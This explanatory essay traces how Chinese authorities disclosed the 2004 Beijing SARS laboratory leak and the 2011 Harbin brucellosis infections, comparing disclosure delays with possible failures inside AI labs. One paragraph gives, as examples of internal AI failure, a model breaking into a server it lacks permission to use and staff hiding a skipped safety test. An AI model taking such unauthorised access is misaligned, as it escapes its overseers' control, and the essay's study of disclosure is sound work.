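# How China has disclosed laboratory and vaccine-plant leaks, and what that suggests about failures inside its AI labs

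## What counts as a laboratory leak, and as disclosing one

In the first months of 2004, four researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, the pneumonia that had spread around the world the year before. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to five more people. In July and August 2019, a state-owned factory in the north-western city of Lanzhou, which made *Brucella* vaccine for livestock, released live bacteria in its waste gas. By the end of November 2020, the authorities had tested 68,571 people there and found antibodies in 10,528. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists both cases among the seven best studied anywhere. That makes them the natural cases for studying how Chinese institutions behave when they know about a dangerous leak before anyone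 else does.

A laboratory leak is an accidental release of a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) from a laboratory or a plant that grows it, or an infection someone picks up there. Vaccine plants count because they grow the same organisms, often in far larger amounts. At Pirbright in England, the source of a 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the vaccine maker was using 10,000 litres of the virus, while the research institute next door used tiny quantities.

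Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The 80% that reached the community is probably far too high as an estimate for leaks in general, because journals rarely report cases in which a technician catches something, recovers and infects nobody.

### Containment, and how it fails quietly

Laboratories sort their precautions into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's health-preparedness agency, describes them roughly as follows. BSL-1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and needs no special equipment. BSL-2 is for moderate risks, and adds self-closing, lockable doors and a means of decontaminating waste. BSL-3 is for microbes that can travel through the air and kill. Staff handle them in sealed or ventilated cabinets, and air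 flows only from the corridor into the laboratory. BSL-4 is for pathogens that have no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear air-supplied suits or use fully enclosed cabinets.

The Beijing institute had a BSL-3 laboratory for SARS. BSL-3 is also the recommended level for *Brucella*, because breathing in 10 to 100 of the bacteria is enough to infect someone (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*).

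These precautions protect people only from pathogens kept behind them, and much ordinary research happens elsewhere. A researcher who wants to look at a virus under an electron microscope will normally kill it first and then carry it to the microscope room. Treatment meant to kill a pathogen so that people can handle or discharge it safely is called inactivation. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) describes how a laboratory should validate an inactivation method by measuring whether anything is still alive afterwards. If nobody checks and the method doesn't work, people handle live pathogen in an unprotected room, believing that it is dead.

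*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a failed inactivation in a vaccine project, reported in 2004. The researchers believed that heat had killed their anthrax bacteria until 49 of 50 injected mice quickly died. None of the researchers caught anthrax. Failed inactivation is also the suspected route of infection in Beijing. UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says* reported that neither of the two researchers then known to be infected was known to have experimented on live SARS virus. In Lanzhou, the treatment that failed was an expired disinfectant.

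People notice a needle prick but not breathing in a few droplets. Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia (2025), in *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections*, collected 125 infections that laboratory workers had apparently caught by inhalation. In 101 of these cases, the original reports identified no particular procedure as the cause. *Virology laboratory biohazards*, a later experimental paper, attributes those 101 to routine work rather than accidents. That goes further than the evidence allows, because some may have followed an accident that nobody saw or admitted. In either case, the organisation had no event to report on the day the worker was infected.

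*Brucella* often infects people without an obvious accident. Broken tubes and similar accidents explain only about a fifth of laboratory infections with it, according to *Laboratory Exposures to Brucellae and Implications for Bioterrorism* (Yagupsky and Baron, 2005). In one outbreak the paper describes, three of the seven people who fell ill had only visited the building briefly and had never entered the room where staff handled the cultures. Shared ventilation has carried the bacteria to distant parts of a building, and a plant that vents live bacteria outdoors can spread them through a neighbourhood. Of 21 infected employees at vaccine plants in Argentina, only five could recall an accidental exposure, according to a study summarised in *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* (Vives-Soto, Puerta-García and colleagues, 2024). An employer that relied on staff to report accidents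 would have missed most of those infections.

### Two diseases that surface at different speeds

SARS is a coronavirus infection that spreads between people, mainly through the air. WHO's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* gives an incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms) of usually two to seven days and at most about ten. Fever comes first, and lung symptoms follow three to seven days later. Between 10% and 20% of patients need a breathing tube, and about 9.6% die. A SARS leak is therefore hard to conceal for long, because someone who catches it at work may well be in hospital within two weeks, and may infect nurses and relatives who have no connection with the laboratory.

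Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of cattle, sheep, goats and pigs that people mostly catch from animals or unpasteurised milk. It causes flu-like symptoms and almost never passes from person to person. WHO's *Brucellosis* (2020) gives an incubation period of one week to two months and warns that symptoms are often so mild that a doctor may not consider the disease. Deaths are rare, though treatment takes about six weeks of antibiotics and roughly a fifth of treated patients relapse, by Yagupsky and Baron's figures. They also mention seven laboratory workers infected in a single exposure whose first symptoms appeared over a span of five months. Even in a citywide outbreak, any one clinic would see what looked like a few unexplained fevers.

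Vaccine strains make it even harder to say what counts as a leak. The animal vaccines contain live bacteria weakened by breeding, which can still infect people, often without making them ill. Vives-Soto and colleagues report that 47 of 115 workers at a Spanish vaccine plant had antibodies to *Brucella*, but none had developed the disease.

Blood tests can detect past infections through antibodies, which are proteins that the immune system makes against a particular microbe and that outlast it. In brucellosis, one class of antibody appears early and lasts for weeks or months, while another can remain for months to years after recovery, according to *Brucellosis Seropositivity Using Three Serological Tests and Associated Risk Factors*, a study of slaughterhouse workers in South Africa. In *Duration of Antibody Responses after Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2007)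 followed 176 former SARS patients and found that antibodies lasted two years on average. Antibodies allowed officials to identify in May 2004 two SARS infections that had happened in Beijing in February.

An antibody-positive person is someone whose blood shows exposure to the pathogen. The person may be ill, may have been ill, or may never have had symptoms. The usual *Brucella* tests cannot distinguish a vaccine strain from a wild one, so a positive result in someone who works with sheep is not by itself evidence that the bacteria came from a factory. Genetic tests can distinguish the strains if bacterial DNA is still present. The number of people found to be antibody-positive also depends heavily on whom the authorities test and how soon. If they test only the staff, the count leaves out anyone else who was exposed.

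An inside signal is evidence of a failure that only the responsible organisation can see, such as a staff blood test or a sick employee who has not yet gone to a hospital. An outside signal is evidence beyond the organisation's control, such as a patient in an unrelated hospital. SARS produces outside signals quickly, but brucellosis may produce only inside signals for months, and those are found only if somebody looks.

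### The event, the source and the scale

An authority that discloses a leak has up to three things to admit publicly: the event (people are infected), the source (the infection came from a particular laboratory or plant), and the scale (how many people are affected). It can admit one while denying another. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, residents heard in 1980 that the cause was contaminated meat. By then the Soviet Union had more or less conceded the event, but Dhawan and colleagues note that Boris Yeltsin admitted the source only thirteen years after the leak.

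Each of the three also has two audiences, an institute's superiors and the public. An institute can inform its superiors within hours while the public hears nothing for months, so whether it reported promptly depends on the audience.

An invented case shows how much this matters. A vaccine plant releases bacteria on day 0, and the first worker falls ill on day 20. The plant tells the city's health officials on day 30, and on day 34 the city posts a short notice that several people have an infection. Investigators trace the outbreak to the plant's exhaust on day 60 and inform the province, but the public doesn't learn of this until day 95. A neighbourhood survey finished on day 150 finds antibodies in 3,000 residents. The city publishes that number on day 400.

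| What is admitted | Superiors know | Public knows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Day 30 | Day 34 | 4 days |
| Source | Day 60 | Day 95 | 35 days |
| Scale | Day 150 | Day 400 | 250 days |

The city took 34 or 400 days to disclose the leak after the first release, depending on which admission counts as disclosure. Measured from the first illness, the delay was 14 or 380 days. A disclosure delay is therefore only worth quoting with its start (the first release or the first illness) and its end (the admission of the event, the source or the scale).

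The last column, the time between superiors learning of a leak and the public learning of it, is the most useful for judging candour. An institution cannot disclose a leak it has not discovered, and with brucellosis even a model institution would not discover one for the first few weeks. The delay after superiors know is a closer measure of willingness to disclose, although some of it will be honest checking. It is also the hardest column to fill in for real cases, because public notices carry dates, while the date on which superiors were told usually stays in a file, if it was recorded at all.

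### Who tells whom in China

In outline, an institute or hospital reports an outbreak to the district or city health authority, which reports it to the province, which reports it to the national health ministry, now called the National Health Commission. Centres for disease control, or CDCs, do the technical work of testing and tracing. In practice, local CDCs report to their local health commissions and governments rather than to the national CDC, the political scientist Dali Yang writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). So the people who first hear of a leak tend to work for the government of the place where it happened, which has reason to worry about blame, alarm and the local economy.

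After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a way around this, an online system through which hospitals report cases directly to the national CDC. Changhao (2025), in *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature, calls it the largest such system in the world. A law in force since November 2025 gives hospitals two hours to use it in an emergency, according to RTHK's *New law to speed up responses to health crises* (2025). The system has not always worked. By Yang's account, the head of the national CDC first learned of the Wuhan outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic from social media, on 30 December 2019. (The origin of that outbreak remains unsettled, so it is evidence about reporting and not about leaks.) The system also depends on doctors recognising a disease, so they cannot use it to report a leak that has not yet produced a recognised patient.

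Laboratories that work with animals come under a different ministry. The national veterinary authority supervises their safety, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary of China's regulation on laboratory biosafety. An animal pathogen can therefore leak from a laboratory overseen by agricultural authorities and infect people who become patients in the health system, and someone has to connect the leak with the patients.

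The public is the last to be told. Until a revision of the infectious-disease law took effect in September 2025, Changhao writes, only higher-level authorities could publish regular data on infectious diseases, though a city could still issue notices about a particular outbreak, as Lanzhou did.

### Why compare AI labs with virus labs

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that develops AI models near the limit of current capability. An internal AI failure is a dangerous or unauthorised action by a model, or a serious safety lapse, during training, testing or in-house use. Examples include a model breaking into a server it has no permission to use, or a team skipping a safety test and hiding the fact. Pathogen leaks are a useful comparison because they put organisations in much the same position: specialists learn of a dangerous failure first, outsiders can't easily check, and the news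 has to pass through people whom it may embarrass. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because an AI failure may leave less of it. A microbe that escapes can put strangers in hospital and leave antibodies that a blood test can detect a year later, whereas a model that misbehaves in testing may leave only computer logs, which the company owns and can delete. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and test it, but a failure during training may not show up in the finished model.

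## Beijing, 2004: SARS infections at the Institute of Virology

The National Institute of Virology belonged to China's national CDC and was in a crowded residential part of Beijing. In 2003 the health ministry made it one of six places allowed to store SARS virus. All the infected researchers worked in its Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory, which had begun working on SARS alongside its usual research on stomach viruses.

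Most of the detail about the outbreak comes from two accounts. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) draws on official case files. Liang was deputy head of Beijing's health bureau, and China CDC holds the journal's copyright, so this is an insiders' account. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, by Demaneuf, collects Chinese press reports and official texts. It was written for DRASTIC, a group that campaigns on the origin of Covid-19 and so has a reason to make the 2004 case look bad. Demaneuf's review is most useful as a guide to the Chinese originals, and at least one of its charges is wrong.

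### Ten weeks from the first fevers to the alarm

Around 8 February 2004, two researchers who had been experimenting with SARS virus developed fever and diarrhoea. The date comes from press reports that Demaneuf cites; Liang and colleagues give only early February. The Chinese press called the researchers Cui and Ren (a pseudonym). They went to different hospitals and recovered, and neither is known to have infected anyone.

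On 7 March Song, a 26-year-old graduate student from Anhui province, began a short placement in the same laboratory. Her own research was on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in small children. She finished on 22 March, took the train home to Anhui, about 1,000 kilometres away, and had a fever by 25 March. Cold medicine and antibiotics didn't help. She went back to Beijing by train, and on 29 March Jiangong Hospital admitted her with pneumonia. Her mother came to look after her, and on 2 April they took a train back to Anhui, where two more hospitals treated Song.

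A 20-year-old nurse who had cared for Song at Jiangong Hospital fell ill on 5 April. Her doctors suspected an ordinary lung infection, then tuberculosis, and on 14 April they sent her to a larger hospital with severe pneumonia. Song's mother developed a fever on 8 April and died on 19 April. The same day, the nurse's doctors first suspected SARS, after a chest X-ray. On 21 April the nurse's blood tested positive for SARS antibodies, and the hospital reported her case to the district CDC. Song's blood also tested positive that day, in Anhui.

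On 22 April the health ministry informed WHO of a suspected case, and the public heard about it the same day. By 23 April Xinhua, the state news agency, had published Song's dates at the laboratory, her train journeys, her mother's death and the illness of a 31-year-old man who worked in the same laboratory. Xinhua also wrote that the infections might have come from the laboratory, according to *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004) by CIDRAP, an American infectious-disease news service. Radio Free Asia's *China announces one death from SARS, three other cases* (2004) quoted a ministry statement that experts had tentatively traced the outbreak to infected laboratory workers. The authorities closed the institute on 23 April.

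All of the delay came in the weeks before the nurse's test. The public learned of the event about a day after the test, and of the suspected source a day after that. This was quick by any country's standards, and only a year earlier the government had initially hidden the extent of the SARS epidemic.

### Why nobody recognised it sooner

Part of the delay occurred in hospitals. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) of 28 April reports that doctors had treated or assessed the patients in open wards at seven hospitals, five in Beijing and two in Anhui, before anyone suspected SARS.

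Beijing should have been well prepared. It had counted 2,521 probable SARS cases in 2003, and its health bureau had helped write a manual for handling new ones. But according to Liang and colleagues, the official criteria for a suspected case included contact with a SARS patient, or travel to an affected area, in the previous 14 days. Beijing had no known SARS patients in March 2004, and the criteria did not mention working near the virus. They also required a normal or low white-cell count, and the nurse's was high. The daily nationwide reporting of SARS cases that began during the epidemic continued until 1 April, three days after Song entered hospital, but it missed her because none of her doctors had thought of SARS.

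The institute was much better placed to think of it. Health ministry rules required laboratories like this one to monitor their workers' health and report anything unusual. In July, the ministry published its finding that the laboratory had failed to report several fevers among its staff. Two people had been feverish and one of them had spent two weeks in hospital, yet nobody had paid attention or told anyone. The summary that Demaneuf translates does not identify the two. If they were Ren and Cui, the institute had a strong warning a month before Song arrived, because two people from the same SARS laboratory were ill at the same time.

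Accounts differ on whether the institute knew that Song was ill. The magazine *Caijing* reported that the institute saw nothing suspicious in her symptoms and stopped following her case after her mother took her home. In *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*, a report in the state-run *China Daily*, Zhang (2004) wrote that CDC officials had not noticed her illness and that she had gone to hospital by herself. Song said afterwards that she had never entered a laboratory that stored SARS virus and had never suspected that she had the disease.

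None of this proves concealment. Demaneuf suspects an internal cover-up of the February illnesses but produces no document or witness. The researchers believed their virus was dead, so they had little reason to connect a fever with it. But the health-monitoring rule existed for that situation, and an institute that tested every worker with a fever would not have had to suspect the virus first.

Liang and colleagues date the nurse's exposure to 31 March and the mother's to 3 April, so a phone call on 29 March telling Jiangong Hospital where its new patient had been working might have prevented all seven infections outside the laboratory. Antibody tests on Ren and Cui at the end of February would probably have shown, before Song started work, that live virus was getting out.

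### Eleven infections in three generations

Epidemiologists sort the patients in an outbreak into generations. Here the first generation caught the virus at the institute, the second caught it from Song, and the third caught it from the nurse.

| Generation | Patient | Fell ill | Probable exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ren and Cui, researchers | Early February | Laboratory |
| First | Song, graduate student | 25 March | Laboratory |
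| First | 31-year-old researcher | 17 April | Laboratory |
| Second | Nurse | 5 April | Looking after Song |
| Second | Song's mother (died) | 8 April | Looking after Song |
| Third | Nurse's aunt, mother and father | 16, 17 and 19 April | Looking after the nurse |
| Third | Retired doctor and her daughter-in-law | 19 and 18 April | Sharing the nurse's hospital room |

Officials traced 747 contacts in Beijing between 23 April and 10 May, and 115 in Anhui by 7 May, and quarantined each of them for 14 days. These people had either met a patient or worked at the institute, where they might have caught the virus. The institute's 200 staff went to a hotel about 20 kilometres north of the city (Walgate, *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*, 2004). Twenty-eight of them were still in quarantine on 18 May (CIDRAP, *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear*, 2004). By then more than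 three weeks had passed since doctors isolated the last patient, and WHO declared the chain of transmission broken. On 1 June Beijing closed its SARS headquarters and the ministry stopped its daily reports on the disease (CIDRAP, *China cancels SARS emergency measures*, 2004).

All eleven people had fallen ill by 19 April, two days before the nurse's positive test, so the quarantine came too late to prevent any known infection. It may well have prevented a fourth generation of cases. When the alarm came, the five patients infected by the nurse had been ill for between two and five days, and Song and her mother had travelled across the country by train. The May Day holiday, when millions of people would travel, was about a week away. Nobody else fell ill, partly because of the contact tracing and probably partly because of luck.

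### Virus that the laboratory believed was dead

The Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory used SARS virus that staff had treated to inactivate it. In a BSL-3 laboratory, they mixed live virus with two detergents, 0.5% NP-40 and 1% SDS, and left it in an ice bath for 30 minutes. Detergents can destroy a coronavirus by breaking up its fatty outer coat. Researchers then worked with the treated virus in an ordinary laboratory.

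The method might have been adequate, but the ministry found no plan for testing it and no record of a test. It also found that no academic committee had reviewed the method and that the head of the department had approved it without the authority to do so. Liang and colleagues add that staff did not check individual batches, so a bad batch would have gone unnoticed even if the method usually worked.

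In a July 2004 investigation that Demaneuf summarises, the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that the laboratory was so crowded that staff had moved the refrigerator containing SARS virus into the corridor. Ren took samples from it directly to an ordinary room with an electron microscope. *Caijing* reported that the refrigerator had a padlock and a seal, and that two people kept the key. This nearly met one requirement of China CDC's national interim rules on storing and using the virus (*传染性非典型肺炎病毒的毒种保存、使用和感染动物模型的暂行管理办法*), which called for a locked freezer with two locks and two keepers. The rules also required anyone using the virus to have a BSL-3 laboratory and to handle it in a safety cabinet. These precautions offer little protection if staff take the virus elsewhere because they believe it is harmless.

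The official version matches much of this. Chinascope, a website that excerpts Chinese media, reproduces a *People's Daily* report of 1 July 2004. According to the report, Ren repeatedly took virus out of the BSL-3 laboratory after the Chinese New Year holiday, which fell in late January, and experimented on it in an ordinary laboratory, although no one had strictly verified that it was inactivated. The dates of the experiments fitted when Song and the 31-year-old researcher fell ill.

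Liang and colleagues give four pieces of evidence that the institute was the source:

1. At least four people who worked there had apparently caught SARS.
2. All four came from the Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory.
3. Fluid from the chest of Song's mother contained viral RNA closely matching a strain called HT-S-CoV-2, which the institute used in a laboratory without special containment.
4. It was almost impossible that the researchers had caught the virus from patients elsewhere or from wild animals.

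Together, these pieces of evidence are convincing. The RNA match is the most direct link to the institute, because the mother did not work there. It would be stronger evidence if the paper reported how many differences it found, since SARS strains from 2003 all closely resembled one another. But the cluster of four is hard to explain without a leak from the institute, because nobody else in Beijing was known to have SARS at the time.

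The evidence that badly treated virus was the route is weaker, because it is based on elimination and timing. Neither Song nor the 31-year-old researcher had entered the BSL-3 laboratory in 2004. Ren had, but the investigators found no sign that Ren had infected either of them. The treated virus was in use in the ordinary laboratory around the times the infected workers must have caught SARS, and the treatment was untested. Liang and colleagues write that the method might have left some virus alive, but they report no experiment in which treated virus grew again.

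Ren could also have caught SARS from live virus in the BSL-3 laboratory. The 31-year-old researcher fits the explanation least well. He fell ill on 17 April, so even with an incubation period of 14 days he caught the virus no earlier than 3 April, almost two weeks after Song left. The investigators found no close contact between him and Song, and the last live-virus experiments that WHO knew of were in March. One spill can't account for infections in February, March and April. Either staff repeatedly used badly treated virus, or some surface, freezer or piece of equipment stayed contaminated, and either would be worse than a single accident.

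### An unexplained cause in May, an official one in July

WHO sent experts to Beijing at the ministry's request. In late April, WHO's spokesman in Beijing told Walgate that China had promised the experts full access, including interviews, laboratory records and samples from every surface. According to CIDRAP's *Ill Chinese lab workers didn't handle SARS virus* (2004), they entered the institute with Chinese investigators on 30 April and 4 May.

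By late May, WHO was fairly sure that the institute had been careless, but it did not know which lapse had infected anyone. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) of 5 May reported that no single source or mistake seemed likely to explain both of the infections then known, and left open the possibility that the researchers had caught the virus elsewhere. Two weeks later, WHO's *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004) warned that an exact answer might never emerge and expressed "serious concerns" about how and where the institute had used and stored the virus. *Breaches of safety regulations are probable cause of recent SARS outbreak* (Parry, 2004) reported WHO's view that safety breaches on at least two occasions were probably to blame. In *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (Fleck, 2004), a WHO official who had visited the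 institute said that work practices in its lower-level laboratories had room for improvement.

On 12 May the Chinese authorities had set up their own panel of seven experts, supported by WHO. The experts came from the military's medical academy, Beijing's CDC and China CDC. China CDC ran the institute under investigation, which is a poor arrangement, but the panel's findings were still harsh.

On 1 July the ministry confirmed the institute as the source and classed the outbreak as a major incident due to negligence, according to Radio Free Asia's *Top Chinese disease expert quits over SARS outbreak* (2004), which quoted Xinhua. Besides the untested treatment, its use in an ordinary laboratory and the unreported fevers, the ministry criticised the laboratory for taking on a virus its staff did not know well. The laboratory had given high-risk work to large numbers of graduate students without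 strict safety training, and people had often worked alone in the BSL-3 laboratory, where the rules required two. *Caijing* had already reported that only 20 or 30 of the institute's more than 200 researchers held a certificate for BSL-3 work.

### Nine cases or eleven

The official total of nine covers the people China reported as SARS cases between 22 and 29 April, and leaves out Ren and Cui.

Investigators found two more infections among the institute's staff only because they tested for antibodies after it closed. *Caijing* reported the two cases on 21 May. The ministry first mentioned them, briefly, in its July findings. On 2 July, Zhang's report in *China Daily* still described an outbreak that had started with two researchers and infected nine people.

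WHO mentioned the February infections in 2004, so Demaneuf is wrong to write that it never did so at the time and to treat the lower number as an omission by WHO as well as China. Liang and colleagues cite a WHO update of 2 July 2004 for the infections, and Demaneuf's own introduction quotes a WHO document from October 2004 that describes two additional cases at the laboratory with a compatible illness in February. WHO's public statements in May left them out, but the staff were tested only that month, and it isn't clear when WHO saw the results.

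Counting nine is also defensible, because doctors diagnosed those patients while they were ill and could establish when their symptoms began and, for the seven infected outside the laboratory, whom they had met. The evidence for Ren and Cui was a blood test three months later and a remembered fever. Liang and colleagues, who count eleven, put question marks in their table for the dates of those two illnesses.

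Still, the choice of total matters more for judging the laboratory than for judging the outbreak. Counting eleven cases instead of nine adds about a fifth to the number of patients but doubles the number of researchers infected at work, from two to four. It also puts the start of the failure more than six weeks earlier.

It also changes the disclosure delays. The table counts them in days from 8 February, when Ren and Cui fell ill, and from 25 March, when Song had a fever.

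| Public admission | Date | Days from 8 February | Days from 25 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: suspected SARS in Beijing | 22 April | 74 | 28 |
| Source: laboratory possible | 23 April | 75 | 29 |
| Source: laboratory confirmed by the ministry | 1 July | 144 | 98 |
| Scale: nine cases | 28 April | 80 | 34 |
| Scale: two earlier infections, in *Caijing* | 21 May | 103 | 57 |
| Scale: two earlier infections, from the ministry | 1 July | 144 | 98 |

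The public learned of the event about one day after the district health authorities did. The ministry publicly admitted the two February infections 41 days after a magazine had reported them. It may have spent some of that time checking. But in April it had named the laboratory as a suspect on much thinner evidence, so it was evidently able to publish a provisional finding when it wanted to.

### Who lost their jobs

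Early reports of the penalties were muddled. China Daily's *CDC director resigns for SARS outbreak* (2004), published on the morning of 1 July, reported that Li Liming, the director of China CDC, had resigned along with "several others" and that four colleagues faced discipline. Radio Free Asia said all four worked at the virology institute.

Zhang's report the next day is clearer, and it agrees with the Chinese news agency text that Chinascope excerpts. Li Liming and one of his deputies, Yang Xiaoguang, resigned. The ministry removed three other officials from their posts: Ruan Li, who directed the virology institute, and two people whom Demaneuf identifies as its deputy director, Dong Xiaoping, and the head of the diarrhoea laboratory, Wang Jianwei. All five also received other disciplinary punishments. Ren escaped punishment as a student without direct responsibility, and the senior scientist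 who had guided the laboratory into SARS research also went unpunished.

The head of the national disease-control agency resigned over a laboratory's safety practices, which was a serious consequence even if nobody's career ended. Demaneuf understates the penalties by calling them mostly symbolic. His evidence is that Wang's CV has him working at the institute until 2006 and that Dong was its deputy director again by 2012.

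The threat of punishment may also have discouraged staff from reporting symptoms. In December 2003, after a SARS researcher in Taiwan caught the virus at work, a senior health ministry official said on national television that causing an infection through a laboratory accident would be a crime against the people. A researcher who developed a fever seven weeks later had good reason to hope it was flu. The July findings rightly led to punishment for the failure to report as well as for the leak, but by then everyone at the institute had seen what happened to the people in charge once a leak became known.

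### Praise for the response and a complaint about the account

WHO's statement of 18 May commended China for acting swiftly, through extensive contact tracing and quarantine, once it had recognised and reported the outbreak. The praise is deserved, but WHO carefully limited it to the period from about 21 April, which excludes the weeks in which Song was travelling with a fever.

"I was hoping for a full, more open account of what happened," Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert, told the journal *Science* in July, in a remark quoted by Demaneuf. Della-Porta had led WHO's investigations of the SARS laboratory infections in Singapore and Taiwan the year before, but had no part in the Beijing investigation.

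He had a point, since by Demaneuf's account only extracts of the official analysis ever became public. The published findings state plainly what kinds of failure occurred but give few particulars. They do not explain how the 31-year-old researcher caught the virus in April, or when the institute's managers learned that Ren and Cui had been ill. Insiders told reporters where the refrigerator was, a detail that makes the story much easier to understand. The Chinese press could publish such details in 2004, and did so within weeks.

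One of those reports, published in July by the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, described an investigation report that some journalists had obtained. According to that document, health ministry leaders inspected the institute's BSL-3 laboratory in February 2004, the month Ren and Cui fell ill, and found problems. They asked China CDC for a plan to fix them, but China CDC did not seriously carry it out. Demaneuf wonders whether the two illnesses prompted the inspection. There is no evidence that they did, and it was more likely part of a round of inspections that had begun in December. Either way, that account means the ministry knew the laboratory had safety problems about two months before the outbreak became public.

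## Reporting rules after 2004 and the Harbin infections

On 8 July 2004, a week after the health ministry confirmed that the SARS outbreak had come from the Institute of Virology, executive vice-minister Gao Qiang demanded strict monitoring and reporting of researchers' health. Gao also suggested setting aside hospitals for researchers who fell ill, according to Xinhua's *Official urges strengthening of lab safety* (2004). On 12 November the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote much of this into law in its *Regulation on the Bio-safety Management of Pathogenic Microbe Labs* (2004).

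### Nine hours from the laboratory to the ministry

The regulation divides pathogens into four classes and defines the top two as "highly pathogenic". Most of the reporting duties apply only to those two. *Brucella* is in the second class, according to a 2008 notice from the agriculture ministry.

When a laboratory worker develops symptoms that fit infection with a highly pathogenic microbe the laboratory handles, the laboratory's head must tell the institution's infection-control staff and send someone with the worker to a doctor. The worker must tell the doctor which pathogens he or she has recently handled and how dangerous they are. If a pathogen leaks, laboratory workers must contain it and tell the infection-control staff, who then investigate. A series of deadlines begins once they confirm an infection or a leak.

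| Who reports | To whom | Time allowed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution | Its supervising department and the county health or veterinary authority | 2 hours | 2 |
| County authority | County government, higher authorities and the national ministry | 2 hours | 4 |
| County government | City government | 2 hours | 6 |
| City government | Provincial government | 2 hours | 8 |
| Provincial government | National ministry | 1 hour | 9 |

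The ministry should therefore hear within four hours from the county's health or veterinary officials, and again within nine through the chain of governments. This is a sensible precaution, since a mayor who withholds the news can't stop the other report. Separately, a hospital that recognises a laboratory infection has two hours to tell its county authority, which has two more to alert the authority where the laboratory is. That would help in a case like Song's, where the patient is found in another province.

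The regulation's main weakness is that the two-hour deadline starts only after staff confirm that a colleague's fever came from work. The regulation sets no time limit for the internal investigation, so the deadline may never start. The Institute of Virology made no such confirmation in February 2004. The duty to tell the doctor might not have helped with Song either, because she believed she had never been in a laboratory that stored SARS virus.

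### Yearly check-ups and mild penalties

Laboratories that work with highly pathogenic microbes must monitor their workers' health, examine them every year and keep health records. They must also keep records of their experiments for at least 20 years, which would help anyone reconstructing a leak later. A yearly examination would probably have come too late in Beijing, where the alarm came ten weeks after the first fevers. It could be more useful for a slower disease like brucellosis, but only if the doctor tests for antibodies, which the regulation doesn't require.

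Anyone who fails to report symptoms or a leak receives a warning and an order to put things right. An institution that fails to report a leak also receives a warning. There are no fines for concealment. Heavier penalties apply only if disease spreads or there are other serious consequences. The institution must then remove or dismiss the people responsible, the laboratory can lose its licences, and any crimes are prosecuted.

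On paper, this gives the head of a laboratory little reason to report a small leak. Officials close and investigate a laboratory that reports one, while hiding it risks only a warning if nobody else falls ill. The regulation also doesn't promise lighter treatment to people who report themselves.

### No duty to tell the public

No clause in the biosafety regulation requires anyone to tell the public about a leak. The closest is a general instruction that officials should carry out their duties fairly, openly and efficiently. If a leak might cause an epidemic, the regulation refers officials to other laws, mainly the infectious-disease law, which has a chapter on reporting and publishing outbreaks. So an institute that informed its superiors within two hours and told no one else would have complied fully with the regulation.

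The State Council has amended the regulation three times, but the reporting deadlines, the yearly examination and the penalties for not reporting have stayed as they were in 2004. In 2016 it eased the approval of research projects on human pathogens, and in 2018 it abolished a separate certificate that laboratories had needed for high-risk work. The State Council's *Decision on Amending and Abolishing Certain Administrative Regulations* (2024), in force since January 2025, lets BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories do some work with highly pathogenic microbes if an official list permits it. It also renamed the required emergency plans, which now cover "biosafety incidents" and not just infections. Separate laws passed from 2020 onward added other duties.

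### Four untested goats

Six years after the regulation, students at Northeast Agricultural University in Harbin caught brucellosis in class. Staff had bought four goats from a farm in the city without asking for the required quarantine certificate, and teachers didn't have the animals tested before using them, according to Xinhua's *病山羊未经检验躺上实验台 28人感染病菌* (2011). This counts as a laboratory leak because the students were infected in a university laboratory, even though the bacteria came in with the goats.

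The university later worked out that the goats had exposed 110 students, four teachers and two technicians in five practical classes. Twenty-seven students and one teacher caught the disease, about a quarter of those exposed. The university put the period of risk between 4 November 2010 and 31 March 2011. That period begins before the goats were bought, which Xinhua says was in December, but the university may have been cautious.

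Students in an anatomy class on 19 December told Xinhua that the goat used in the class was thin and plainly unwell, and that the room was as dirty as a storehouse. The teacher had brought his own instruments and began without gloves. Zielinska writes in *Chinese Biosafety Concerns* that the students had no gloves either, but the students said the teacher had told them to bring some and a few did. They had no disinfectant for their hands, and the next class used the room before anyone had disinfected it.

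### Six months of silence

The first known patient was a student the press gave the pseudonym Wang Yongjie. Wang had been in the December class and developed a high fever, sweating and joint pain in January 2011 (Lu, 2011, *Dean, secretary deposed after group infection*). Another student went home for the winter holiday with a fever and a painful thigh, and a doctor diagnosed arthritis. She later missed lectures because she couldn't climb to a sixth-floor classroom.

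The infections were discovered through a male student who fell ill on 4 March. The university's hospital treated him for two days with little success, and he moved to another hospital, which found *Brucella* antibodies on 14 March. More positive tests followed until May. Shine's *Students ill after dissecting goats* reports that the university had launched medical checks, so it did look for other cases. But at least one student got tested only because she heard that others were infected.

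| Date | What happened | Days after the 19 December class |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | First known illness | 13 to 43 |
| 4 March | Male student falls ill | 75 |
| 14 March | First positive test | 85 |
| 3 September | *China Youth Daily* reports the infections | 258 |
| 5 September | University holds a press conference | 260 |

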